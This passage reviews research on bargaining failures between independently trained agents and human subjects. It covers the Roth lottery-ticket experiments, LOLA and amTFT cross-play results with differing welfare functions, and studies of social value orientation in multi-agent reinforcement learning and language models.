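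One objection to premise 4 is that agents could talk after deployment. Announcing a choice of concert does not resolve the disagreement if the partner objects, but the agents could discuss principles instead, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training them to deliberate about which axioms to accept. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that the agents would face "incompatibility problems all the way down", because every choice of principle favours one side. They would have to bargain over the principle, then over how to settle that dispute, and so on.

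The regress means that talking can't guarantee agreement, but agreement may still be likely. People often end such disputes by splitting the difference or accepting a procedure that neither side likes much. The Center accepts that many agents might be reasonable enough to do the same, but sees no guarantee that training will favour such agents.

Agents could also learn from a failed match. If each copies its partner's last choice, they swap concerts and fail again. If each switches with probability 1/2, there is an even chance that exactly one of them switches, so they need two more rounds on average to match. This delay matters little in a long series of concerts. But learning doesn't help if the first failure is a war or triggers an irrevocable commitment, the kinds of cases that worry the Center. Developers may also hesitate to train such flexible agents, because a partner that never switches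 would always get its favourite.

### Asking what "we" should do

Another proposal is that players should reason as a team. Each player asks "what should we do?" and then does its part, rather than asking "what should I do, given what you will do?" Suppose a match on Bach gave (2,2) and a match on Stravinsky gave (1,1). Both would be equilibria, so a player who expected the other to choose Stravinsky would choose it too. Players who reasoned as a team would both choose Bach, because matching on Bach is better for both of them.

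This doesn't work in the running game, because the players disagree about what is best for the team. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that an equal split may stand out to bargainers, but that the largest total is another possible cue when totals differ. The players therefore need a welfare function before they can use team reasoning to choose an outcome.

A sense of common purpose may still help when both players recognise the same cue. In an experiment by Xue (2017), pairs completed a treasure hunt together and then separately decided how to divide the reward. The joint activity made them more likely to coordinate on the division that stood out. Xue also notes that such cues work less well as payoffs become more unequal.

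### Dividing lottery tickets

Around 1980, the economist Alvin Roth and colleagues studied bargaining between people who had two plausible ideas of a fair division. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes the basic design. Two people at separate computers divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a personal prize. If they don't agree before a deadline, neither gets anything. Because each person either wins the prize or doesn't, the number of tickets measures expected utility whatever the person's attitude to risk. The Nash solution is therefore 50 tickets each, even if the prizes differ.

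With prizes of $20 and $5, an equal division of tickets gives expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. Equalising expected winnings would mean giving 20 tickets to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other, so that each could expect $4.

In the first experiment, from 1979, one game had prizes of $1.25 and $3.75. When people knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average. Fully equalising expected money would have required a difference of 50. Results also varied much more from pair to pair when both prizes were known. In a game where both prizes were $1, so that the two principles agreed, every pair divided the tickets equally.

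*Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining* (Roth, Malouf and Murnighan, 1980) tested whether this depended on money by stating the prizes in chips, whose cash value could differ between the players. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that players who knew the other's prize in chips but not in money still divided the tickets about equally. This information was strategically equivalent to knowing the money prizes in the earlier experiment. So we can't tell from the payoffs and available moves alone which principles people will regard as relevant.

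Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied who knew both prizes, using prizes of $20 and $5. In half of the games, both players also knew what information the other had. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, gives the percentage of negotiations that ended without agreement:

| Who knew both prizes | Players knew what the other knew | Players did not know |
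|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, reports that disagreements in the three experiments were most common when both players could apply more than one norm, or when they were unsure what the other knew. The figures above support the second explanation better. When both players learn both prizes, failures rise from 8 to 26 percent in the right-hand column, but only from 14 to 17 percent in the left-hand column. Competing principles seem to increase failures more when people are also unsure what their partner knows.

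The experiments can't cleanly separate principle from self-interest either, because equal chances favour the player with the $20 prize and equal expected money favours the player with the $5 prize. Crawford reports that when only the $20 player knew both prizes, that player usually refused to reveal the larger one. This left equal chances as the only principle both could apply, and most of the $5 players eventually accepted it, although many suspected they were being treated unfairly.

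In Roth's own explanation of the failures, each player is unsure which norm the other will insist on and in effect randomises between the two norms, so neither has to hold a principle sincerely. Suppose the $20 player demands either 50 or 20 tickets, the $5 player demands either 80 or 50, and each gets what they demand if the total is at most 100. In the randomising equilibrium, the $20 player demands 50 with probability 3/8 and the $5 player demands 80 with probability 3/5. They fail to agree 22.5 percent of the time, which is between the two figures for games where both knew both prizes. Crawford notes that a later, larger experiment found that this model doesn't fully explain how failure rates vary.

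Roth and Schoumaker came closest to training people on different norms. Players with prizes of $40 and $10 each bargained 15 times against a computer that they believed was a person. The computer steered one group towards a 20-80 division of tickets, which equalized expected money, and another towards 50-50. A control group bargained only with people. All three groups then played ten more rounds among themselves, and each player could see how the other had recently bargained. When they agreed, the $40 players averaged 27 tickets in the 20-80 group, 50 in the 50-50 group and 43 in the control group. These differences persisted over the ten rounds. Each trained group failed to agree in 9 of 50 games, compared with 15 of 50 in the control group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

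The experimenters never paired people from different groups, which would have been the human equivalent of cross-play. The $40 players in the 50-50 group had learned that partners give in to a demand for half the tickets, and the $10 players in the 20-80 group had learned that partners give in to a demand for 80 percent. If these players had been paired, both would have had good reason to hold out.

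## Experiments with independently trained reinforcement learners

Stastny and colleagues used software to run the comparison that Roth and Schoumaker had not run with people. They trained pairs of reinforcement learners (programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward), froze their policies, and paired agents from separate training runs. They used two learning methods already known to produce cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. One method has no built-in welfare function, while the other maximises whichever function its developer chooses.

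### Anticipating the partner's next learning step

The first method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary "naive" learner changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own expected payoff and treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA learner instead maximises the payoff it would get after its partner had taken one naive learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, player 1's update is

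change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁*V*₁ + δη (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

where δ and η are step sizes. The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂*V*₁ is how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ is how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term favours policies that make defection unprofitable for the partner. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners defected almost constantly and averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move).

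The same term helps less in the running game. Suppose the players meet for a single round, each chooses Bach with probability 1/2, and that probability is all they can adjust. The naive term moves player 1 towards Bach with strength 1 and player 2 towards Stravinsky with strength 1/2. The LOLA term adds 3η to each of these, so both players push harder for their own favourite, as if the other were about to follow. If η is above 1/6, learning can settle on a mismatch, with player 1 always at Bach and player 2 always at Stravinsky. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" for this kind of reason, since each assumes that it can steer a naive partner and makes no allowance for a partner that is trying to steer it.

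### Tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) proposed the second method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. It extends tit-for-tat to games where no single move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect":

1. Before deployment, train a cooperative policy by rewarding both players with the sum of their payoffs, and a punishment policy by rewarding each player with its own payoff.
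2. Start with the cooperative policy. After each move by the partner, estimate how much more the partner gained than it would have by cooperating, and add this to a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold, switch to the punishment policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. Reset the total and return to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the payoffs in the same way. They noted that without this assumption, agents would also have to agree on how to split the gains, a problem they left for later work. They added that a developer could train with a different cooperative objective without changing the rest of the algorithm.

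Stastny and colleagues' amTFT(*w*) trains the cooperative policy on any welfare function *w*. This is a substantial change, although it requires little new code. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the similar choice between the Nash product and equal normalised gains "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser". Stastny and colleagues also made the punishment harsher by training it to minimise the partner's reward. They estimated the partner's gain using only immediate rewards, because longer simulations were noisy enough to make the agents detect defections that had not happened.

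They trained amTFT agents on two functions, the utilitarian one and an inequity-averse one:

*w* = *V*₁ + *V*₂ − β × (expected gap between *e*₁ and *e*₂)

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are running totals of each player's rewards in which older rewards count for less, and β sets the size of the penalty. The March 2021 draft used a slightly different version with separate penalties for each player being ahead. According to that draft, the two functions were chosen largely for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise them directly, not because they are especially compelling.

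In the running game, a match on Bach gives a total payoff 1 higher than a match on Stravinsky, but it also creates a gap of 3 between the players. Ignoring earlier rounds, the inequity-averse function therefore ranks Stravinsky higher whenever β is above 1/3. Player 1 is never behind, so the penalty grows in proportion to the share of Bach. As β rises, the optimum therefore switches directly from all Bach to all Stravinsky, without passing through a mix of the two. With a large enough β, the optimum is the same as under the egalitarian function.

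### Four environments

The experiments used two games with an obvious way to cooperate and two asymmetric bargaining problems.

| | One obvious way to cooperate | Several defensible ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Temptation to defect** | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Coin Game | Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game |
| **No temptation to defect** | | Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky |

In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns one point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The players' combined score is highest when each collects only its own colour. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, two amTFT agents scored 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two defectors.

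Stastny and colleagues designed the asymmetric version to add a dispute about fairness. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The players earn the largest total reward by always going for the Cooperation coin, but one player benefits more from it. Under a welfare function that penalizes inequality, the player who benefits less could take some Disagreement coins without retaliation.

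### Forty runs of the running game

The March 2021 draft reports average payoffs for 40 training runs of the repeated running game:

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | (2.69, 1.34) | (1.30, 0.70) |
| amTFT, both utilitarian | (3.97, 1.01) | (3.87, 0.97) |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse | (2.00, 2.00) | (2.00, 2.00) |
| amTFT, one of each | | (0.00, 0.00) |

From the LOLA averages, we can infer that in self-play both players chose Bach in about 45 percent of rounds, both chose Stravinsky in about 45 percent, and they chose differently in the remaining 10 percent. In cross-play, they chose differently in about 55 percent of rounds. That is almost exactly the failure rate of the equilibrium in which both players randomise independently, so training had left these agents no better at coordinating with an independently trained partner than players in that equilibrium.

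Most self-play runs ended close to (4,1), (3,1.5) or (2,2). The draft attributes this to the policies remembering only the previous round, which makes it easy to stay at Bach, alternate or stay at Stravinsky. These three patterns happen to maximise the utilitarian, Nash and inequity-averse welfare functions. Nobody had told the agents to follow any of these functions, so differences between training runs were enough to produce the disagreement. When Stastny and colleagues trained LOLA on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the pairs from separate runs cooperated.

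The (0,0) for mismatched amTFT agents is less surprising, because nothing in amTFT makes either agent switch concerts. Suppose player 1 is the utilitarian. When player 2 goes to Stravinsky, it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got at Bach, so player 1 records a gain of −1 for player 2. Player 2 likewise records a gain of −2 for player 1. Neither total ever reaches the punishment threshold, so neither agent changes its behavior. The draft reports the same (0,0) regardless of which player holds which welfare function.

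Sharing a welfare function did not guarantee success either. Stastny and colleagues report discarding some runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to match on Stravinsky. A developer could do the same, since these runs reach a total of 4 and the maximum is known to be 5. In a more complex environment, the developer may not know the maximum. If one run in ten had learned to match on Stravinsky and been kept, 18 percent of the utilitarian pairs would have contained exactly one such agent and scored close to zero.

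### A score that credits the most favourable function

The 2021 paper uses a normalized score to compare games with different payoffs. For each welfare function in the experiment, it divides the outcome's improvement over disagreement by the largest possible improvement. The score is the highest of these fractions. In the running game, (4,1) scores 1 because it is the best utilitarian outcome, (2,2) scores 1 because it is the best inequity-averse outcome, and (0,0) scores 0.

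This avoids judging a utilitarian pair by an egalitarian standard, or the reverse, but it doesn't show who benefits. If the players both choose Bach in four rounds out of five and choose differently in the fifth, they average (3.2, 0.8). If they do the same with Stravinsky, they average (1.6, 1.6). Both results score 0.8, although the first player gets twice as much with Bach and the second gets twice as much with Stravinsky. The score also doesn't show whether a developer got the outcome it wanted. The discarded utilitarian runs that settled on Stravinsky would have scored a perfect 1. Adding another welfare function to the set can raise an outcome's score but never lower it.

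The scores also depend on which payoff counts as zero. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's appendix sets the zero point at −3 for each player, but two defectors get −2 each under the draft's payoffs. If the experiments used those payoffs, constant defection would score 0.5 instead of 0. Cooperation would still score 1, so this doesn't affect the finding that the agents cooperated.

### The seat matters in the coin game

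In the asymmetric Coin Game, separately trained amTFT agents scored 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequity-averse. When one was utilitarian and the other inequity-averse, they scored 0.12 with one assignment of functions to players, far below either matched pair, and 0.92 with the other, above the utilitarian pair. If both assignments are equally likely, mixed pairs average 0.52.

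This is probably because the Cooperation coin favours one player. The table of scores doesn't show which one, so the following interpretation is based on the rules of the game.

If the disadvantaged player is inequity-averse and its partner is utilitarian, the disadvantaged player takes some Disagreement coins to even out the rewards. The partner expected it to go for the Cooperation coin, so the partner records the extra reward as a gain from defection and eventually punishes. Punishment can mean standing still so that nobody collects a Cooperation coin, which would bring both players' rewards close to zero. If the welfare functions are swapped, the advantaged player would tolerate the disadvantaged player taking some Disagreement coins, but the disadvantaged player is now utilitarian and goes for the Cooperation coin anyway. Neither takes more than the other expected, so neither has a reason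 to punish.

In this game, Stastny and colleagues saw amTFT agents mistake a different principle for defection and punish it. If the rest of the interpretation is right, disagreement is most dangerous when each player, following its own principle, claims more than the other's principle allows. When each claims less than the other's principle allows, the surplus generosity goes unused and does little harm.

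The running game doesn't offer this protection, because two overly generous players miss each other just as two stubborn ones do.

*Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes a related mistake. In games with unequal roles, methods that penalise inequality can punish an agent that is cooperating fully because its role brings higher rewards. The agent with lower rewards may also defect to narrow the gap. The paper proposes judging each agent relative to its own range of rewards. In the running game, this would change the rewards for the two matches to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are equally unequal, so an inequity-averse agent would lose its reason to insist on Stravinsky. But that would help only if both developers rescaled the rewards in the same way.

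The coin-game evidence from LOLA is much weaker. Nearly all of LOLA's policies were close to the egalitarian outcome, so this part of the experiment hardly tests disagreement between welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" for comparison, and found little extra failure when they mixed the two groups. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins.

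### How far the results carry

All four games have two players and are very small by current standards. Every agent knew its partner's rewards. LOLA used them in training, and amTFT also needed them after deployment to estimate what the partner had gained. Real negotiators often hide this information, which would give agents more to disagree about. However, real negotiators can usually talk to each other, which these agents could not do.

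The contrast with the Prisoner's Dilemma is also less clear than it looks, because the agents in each pair were trained with the same method. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) used a more elaborate version of the Prisoner's Dilemma to pair agents trained with different methods based on LOLA's approach. SHAPER and M-FOS agents scored about 16 when paired with their own type, but only 7.3 and 5.1 when paired with each other. Agents trained with different methods may therefore fail to cooperate even when there is an obvious way to do so.

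In most of this research, "independently trained" means that the same code was run again from a different random starting point, whereas real developers would write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by varying the details of one training method. They built 22 implementations and kept the 11 that performed well in self-play. Agents from the same implementation scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85, so the extra variation made no meaningful difference. But they used a fully cooperative game and assumed that everyone had agreed on the method. In a bargaining problem, developers may also choose different objectives, and that choice is the most likely to cause trouble.

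### Few follow-up studies

There seems to be no direct replication of these experiments, and few later studies pair reinforcement learners that have different welfare functions. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) comes close, but it trains utilitarian and inequity-averse learners as separate baselines for a new method. Another related study, *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a bargaining game to test how well an algorithm finds equilibria from limited recorded play. A follow-up could use *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which includes a Bach or Stravinsky environment with ready-made partners. In one scenario, a single player who prefers Bach meets seven players who always choose Stravinsky.

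A later method for influencing a partner's learning, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), drops LOLA's imagined learning step. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that under this method, an agent favours actions that help its partner if its own past actions have turned out better than expected, and actions that hurt its partner if they have turned out worse. This encourages reciprocity but does not determine which of several fair-looking splits the agents should reciprocate. Researchers have studied similar questions in language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) covers four repeated games, though not Bach or Stravinsky. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that the seat strongly affected which equilibrium a pair of models chose.

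*A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) is probably the largest cross-play study of bargaining. It uses Deal or No Deal, in which two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide a pool of items. Li and Wellman compared 17 strategies and training methods, with ten random seeds for each. They note that different runs of the same method may adopt different conventions for making offers. For several self-play methods, the best reply to an agent was often another agent trained by the same method, which suggests that the agents had adapted to partners trained the same way. However, the methods differed in how the agents learned, not in which notion of fairness they were trained on. Li and Wellman also assigned the seats at random, which would average out a seat-dependent effect like the gap between 0.12 and 0.92.

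*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to mixing objectives, and its results are more encouraging. It trained agents to negotiate in Deal or No Deal with different objectives, including the Nash product, an inequity-averse score and the agent's own reward. Agents with different objectives could still bargain with each other. The two most competitive agents had Nash products of about 25, which rose to 29 or 30 when they played the fairest agent. With human partners, the agents reached a deal in 526 of 547 games, compared with 482 of 483 between humans. The most cooperative agent's Nash product was slightly lower with humans (41.35) than with other agents (44.51), perhaps because it had learned conventions that people don't share.

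These negotiators had several advantages over the amTFT agents. They could make up to ten offers before the game ended, had trained against a varied population, and updated their beliefs about their partner as they played.

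## When agents weigh others' payoffs differently

The amTFT agents each followed a rule for the group as a whole. Agents can also differ in how much they care about their partner. Psychologists call this social value orientation, the weight someone gives to others' payoffs relative to their own, and express it as an angle. At 0° a person cares only about their own payoff, at 45° they weigh both equally, and at 90° they care only about the other person's. Experiments have mostly found that groups with many different angles do well.

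### Measuring the angle

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes the standard test of social value orientation, which researchers now also give to language models. The test has six choices, each among nine ways to divide points with another person. If someone keeps an average of *K* points and gives an average of *G*, their angle is arctan((*G* − 50)/(*K* − 50)). A person who keeps 80 and gives 65 has an angle of about 26.6°.

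According to *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), altruists have angles above 57.15°, cooperative people between 22.45° and 57.15°, and individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°. Anyone lower is competitive, which means they would give up some of their own payoff to reduce the other person's.

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, turn an angle θ into a reward for learning agents:

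reward = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

With more than two players, the second payoff is the average over all the others.

### Both insisting and both yielding

In the running game, this formula gives player 1 a reward of 4 cos θ + sin θ for a match on Bach and 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ for a match on Stravinsky. Player 1 therefore prefers Bach when tan θ is below 2, or when its angle is below about 63.4°. Player 2 gets cos θ + 4 sin θ from Bach and 2 cos θ + 2 sin θ from Stravinsky, so it prefers Bach when its angle is above about 26.6°.

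| | Player 2 below 26.6° | Player 2 above 26.6° |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 below 63.4°** | Each insists on its own favourite | Both prefer Bach |
| **Player 1 above 63.4°** | Both prefer Stravinsky | Each yields to the other's favourite |

Whether both insist or both yield, they miss each other and get (0,0).

The difference between two agents' angles doesn't reliably predict whether they clash. Agents at 30° and 60° both prefer Bach, whichever of them is player 1. Two agents at 0° clash because each insists on its own favorite concert, and two at 90° clash because each yields to the other. An agent at 0° and one at 45° agree on Bach if the selfish agent is player 1, but clash if it is player 2. If we drew both angles uniformly at random between 0° and 90°, the players would prefer the same concert 58 percent of the time, both insist 21 percent, and both yield 21 percent.

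Two pure altruists in effect play the running game with their payoffs swapped. Player 1 now gets a reward of 1 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, while player 2 gets 4 and 2. They still have a bargaining problem, but each now prefers the outcome that the other originally preferred. *The Gift of the Magi*, an essay on O. Henry's story of the same name, describes a failure of this kind. Della sells her hair to buy a chain for Jim's watch, and Jim sells the watch to buy combs for her hair.

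Competitive agents add a different problem because they may prefer a mismatch to a match that favors the other player. At −15°, player 2's reward from a match on Bach, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4, is about −0.07. This is slightly worse than the 0 it gets from a mismatch, where both players get nothing.

Two players whose angles sum to 90° want the same thing in any two-player game. The cosine of each angle equals the sine of the other, so the formula gives both players the same reward for every outcome. In the running game, players can agree without meeting this condition, for example with angles of 0° and 45°.

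The thresholds depend on the units of payoff. If we double player 2's payoffs, both thresholds move to 45°. An agent at 30° and an agent at 60° still agree, whichever seat each takes, but two agents at 30° now both insist and two at 60° now both yield.

### Why an angle is not a welfare function

Unlike the four standard welfare functions, the weighted sum is impartial only at 45°, where it ranks outcomes as the utilitarian function does. In either seat, an agent at 20° chooses its own favourite outcome and an agent at 80° chooses its partner's, so neither applies a principle that both players could share.

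An agent with an angle between 26.6° and 63.4° chooses Bach from either seat, so in this game we can't distinguish it from a utilitarian. But no angle from 0° to 90° makes an agent choose Stravinsky from both seats, as an egalitarian would, so mixing agents with these angles under this formula can't reproduce the clash between utilitarian and egalitarian agents.

Even the meaning of 45° varies between papers. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat the angle as a target for how the payoffs should compare:

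reward = own payoff − *w* × |target angle − observed angle|

The observed angle is arctan(others' average payoff / own payoff), and *w* sets how much the target matters. A target of 45° now means equal payoffs. In the running game, player 1 observes an angle of 14° at Bach and 45° at Stravinsky, so it prefers Stravinsky if *w* is large enough. Two agents could choose different concerts even if their developers both describe them as 45° agents.

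### Populations with mixed angles

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played in randomly chosen groups of five. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples that regrow only while other apples remain nearby, so taking the last apple in a patch destroys the patch. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. For each game, they trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same angle and 80 in which the angles varied around a mean.

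The table gives average results for some of these populations. Equality runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all receive the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
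| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The all-altruist populations earned a lot, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, and McKee and colleagues think that most agents specialised in helping while a few specialised in accepting the rewards. They therefore compared median returns, which a few high-earning agents can't raise much. The mixed populations had higher medians than the uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

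These results count against the claim that differences in orientation are enough to cause failure, but they are weaker evidence that diversity helps. The uniform populations were at 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed ones had means from 15° to 75°, so the medians also reflect different average angles. The two sets share only the 45° mean, where mixing made little difference. A uniform population at 75° would have been the most useful comparison, but the study had none. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles seemed to help slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

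The populations were also only moderately mixed, with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. Even in a population centred on 45° with the largest of these standard deviations, about nine agents in ten would lie between the running game's two thresholds.

Madhushani and colleagues used a wider range of angles, training agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° for three two-player games. These agents learned clearly different behaviour, while four selfish agents trained for comparison behaved much alike. They then stopped training each group and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as possible against it. They tested the new agents with unfamiliar partners, such as unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players. An agent would score 1 if it had the best result of any tested agent in every scenario.

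| Game | Trained against mixed angles | Trained against selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

In Stag Hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The agent trained against partners that gave varying weight to others' payoffs learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while the agent trained against selfish partners always defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents learned to defect against everyone, because none of their training partners had rewarded cooperation.

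Chicken is the closest of the three games to a bargaining problem. If one player goes straight and the other swerves, they get 5 and 2 respectively, and if both go straight they get nothing. The two outcomes where only one player swerves are both equilibria, and each player prefers the one where the other swerves. Training with mixed partners again produced an agent that adjusted to its partner, but its score was lower. Madhushani and colleagues attribute this to the test partners, most of which tended to defect. Diversity therefore improved generalisation in only one of the three games, by a small margin and with only three training runs per condition.

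### Trained together or trained apart

McKee and colleagues measured agents in the populations where they had trained, so the agents had had time to adapt to one another, and some altruists could become helpers while others became recipients. If two such populations had exchanged members, a group might have consisted entirely of helpers. The experiment shows that agents with different angles can find a workable arrangement when they train together, but it doesn't show whether separately trained populations would find the same one.

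In the running game, more than nine agents in ten would be above 63.4° in the populations with a mean of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. Under the weighted-sum formula, nearly all of them would yield in either seat. Pairs that trained together could still learn to match, some on Bach and others on Stravinsky, but then fail to match with new partners.

Madhushani and colleagues come closer to testing agents trained apart, because their final test used new partners. But they tested selfish agents that had practised against many kinds of behaviour. They did not pair agents that had different angles and came from separate training runs, and their games did not include Bach or Stravinsky.

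Language models from different companies are trained independently. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate and measured the share of the possible joint benefit they achieved. When their goals conflicted most, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini achieved 79.8 percent, compared with 63.7 and 68.2 percent when each played with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank as their goals became more compatible. But the models could talk to each other, and nobody had set their social value orientations, so the gain may come from some other difference between them.

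A group can also have a procedure for choosing between orientations. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave candidate leaders angles from different categories and had language-model voters choose among the candidates' plans for managing a shared resource. Voters most often elected leaders who cared about the group's reward, and groups with elected leaders did better than groups without. But cooperation was best for everyone in that game, so the voters had less to disagree about than the players of the running game.

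Studies of human negotiators don't show that mixed orientations are especially harmful. In *Are individualistic orientations collectively valuable in group negotiation?* (2008), 228 students negotiated in groups of three, with instructions to be cooperative or individualistic, and knew each other's orientations. Groups of individualists achieved higher joint gains than both mixed groups and fully cooperative groups, so mixing alone can't explain the lower gains. *Social Motives in Negotiation* found that selfish, prosocial and mixed pairs could all reach high joint gains, partly by different strategies.

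*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) gives the clearest warning about mixing selfish and altruistic agents. In its theoretical model of road traffic, adding altruistic drivers makes congestion worse, in the worst case, than if every driver were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or 100%.

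The result depends on the network. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) studies a simpler case in which each driver picks a single road and delays grow linearly with traffic. If a share α of drivers is altruistic, total delay is at most (4 − 2α)/(3 − α) times the minimum. This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 with half and 1 with all. Both papers give worst-case bounds, which don't measure how often a mixture of drivers would cause trouble in practice.

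### One goes first and the other yields

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (July 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues looked for the orientations that make an encounter succeed. They recorded 3,456 interactions among 96 people. In each, one person controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle approaching the same crossing. Both started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50, while a collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. Each player wanted to go first, but either order was far better than a collision.

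The researchers calculated both players' angles throughout each encounter. In the smoothest crossings, the sum of the angles quickly reached about 90°. In less smooth ones, the sum dipped below 90° and recovered, or kept fluctuating. In collisions, it stayed below 90°. This fits the running game, where angles that sum to 90° guarantee that the players agree.

However, Yang and colleagues calculated these angles from speed, counting faster players as more selfish, so the angles don't measure how much the players cared about each other. The two angles sum to exactly 90° when one player is as far above the average speed as the other is below it, after adjusting for the difference between walking and driving. When the two are faster than average overall, the sum is below 90°. The finding is therefore close to the observation that people collide when neither slows down.

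Their intervention is better evidence that complementary behaviour helps. They instructed language models to keep the outcome predictable, complement the other player's orientation, and respect whichever player had the advantage in position or speed. They tested the instructions separately on only one model, and each reduced the estimated risk of collision. They then trained a small, fast network to imitate that model when it was given all three instructions, and had the network play against 24 new people. These human-network pairs scored 43 percent more in total than pairs of people had.

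When copies of the same network played each other, they did much worse without the instruction about advantage, because they had no cue for which copy should go first. In the running game, requiring complementary angles doesn't settle which player should yield either. Angles of 0° and 90° sum to 90° in either order, but the players choose Bach if player 1 is the selfish one and Stravinsky if player 2 is. If a developer gives every copy of an agent the same fixed angle, two copies are complementary only when that angle is 45°. At any other angle, the agent would need some cue about when to yield.

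### The same target in unequal roles

Agents can also come into conflict when they all have the same angle. In experiments in *Fairness over Equality*, ten agents harvested apples and could "zap" each other out of the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5. All ten had a target angle of 45° under the formula that rewards equal payoffs.

Both types zapped others equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, apparently because the low earners were aiming at them to narrow the gap. When the researchers used a penalty for inequality instead of a target angle, the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

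Comparing each agent's reward with its own usual range removed the gap in how often the two types were zapped. We can't attribute this to the comparison alone, because the researchers also chose different weights for different types of agent and changed how agents learned about each other's rewards. The target-angle method was also a weak baseline in the Coin Game, one of their two games. The *Fairness over Equality* appendix shows that it did worse there than the inequality penalty even when the agents had equal roles.

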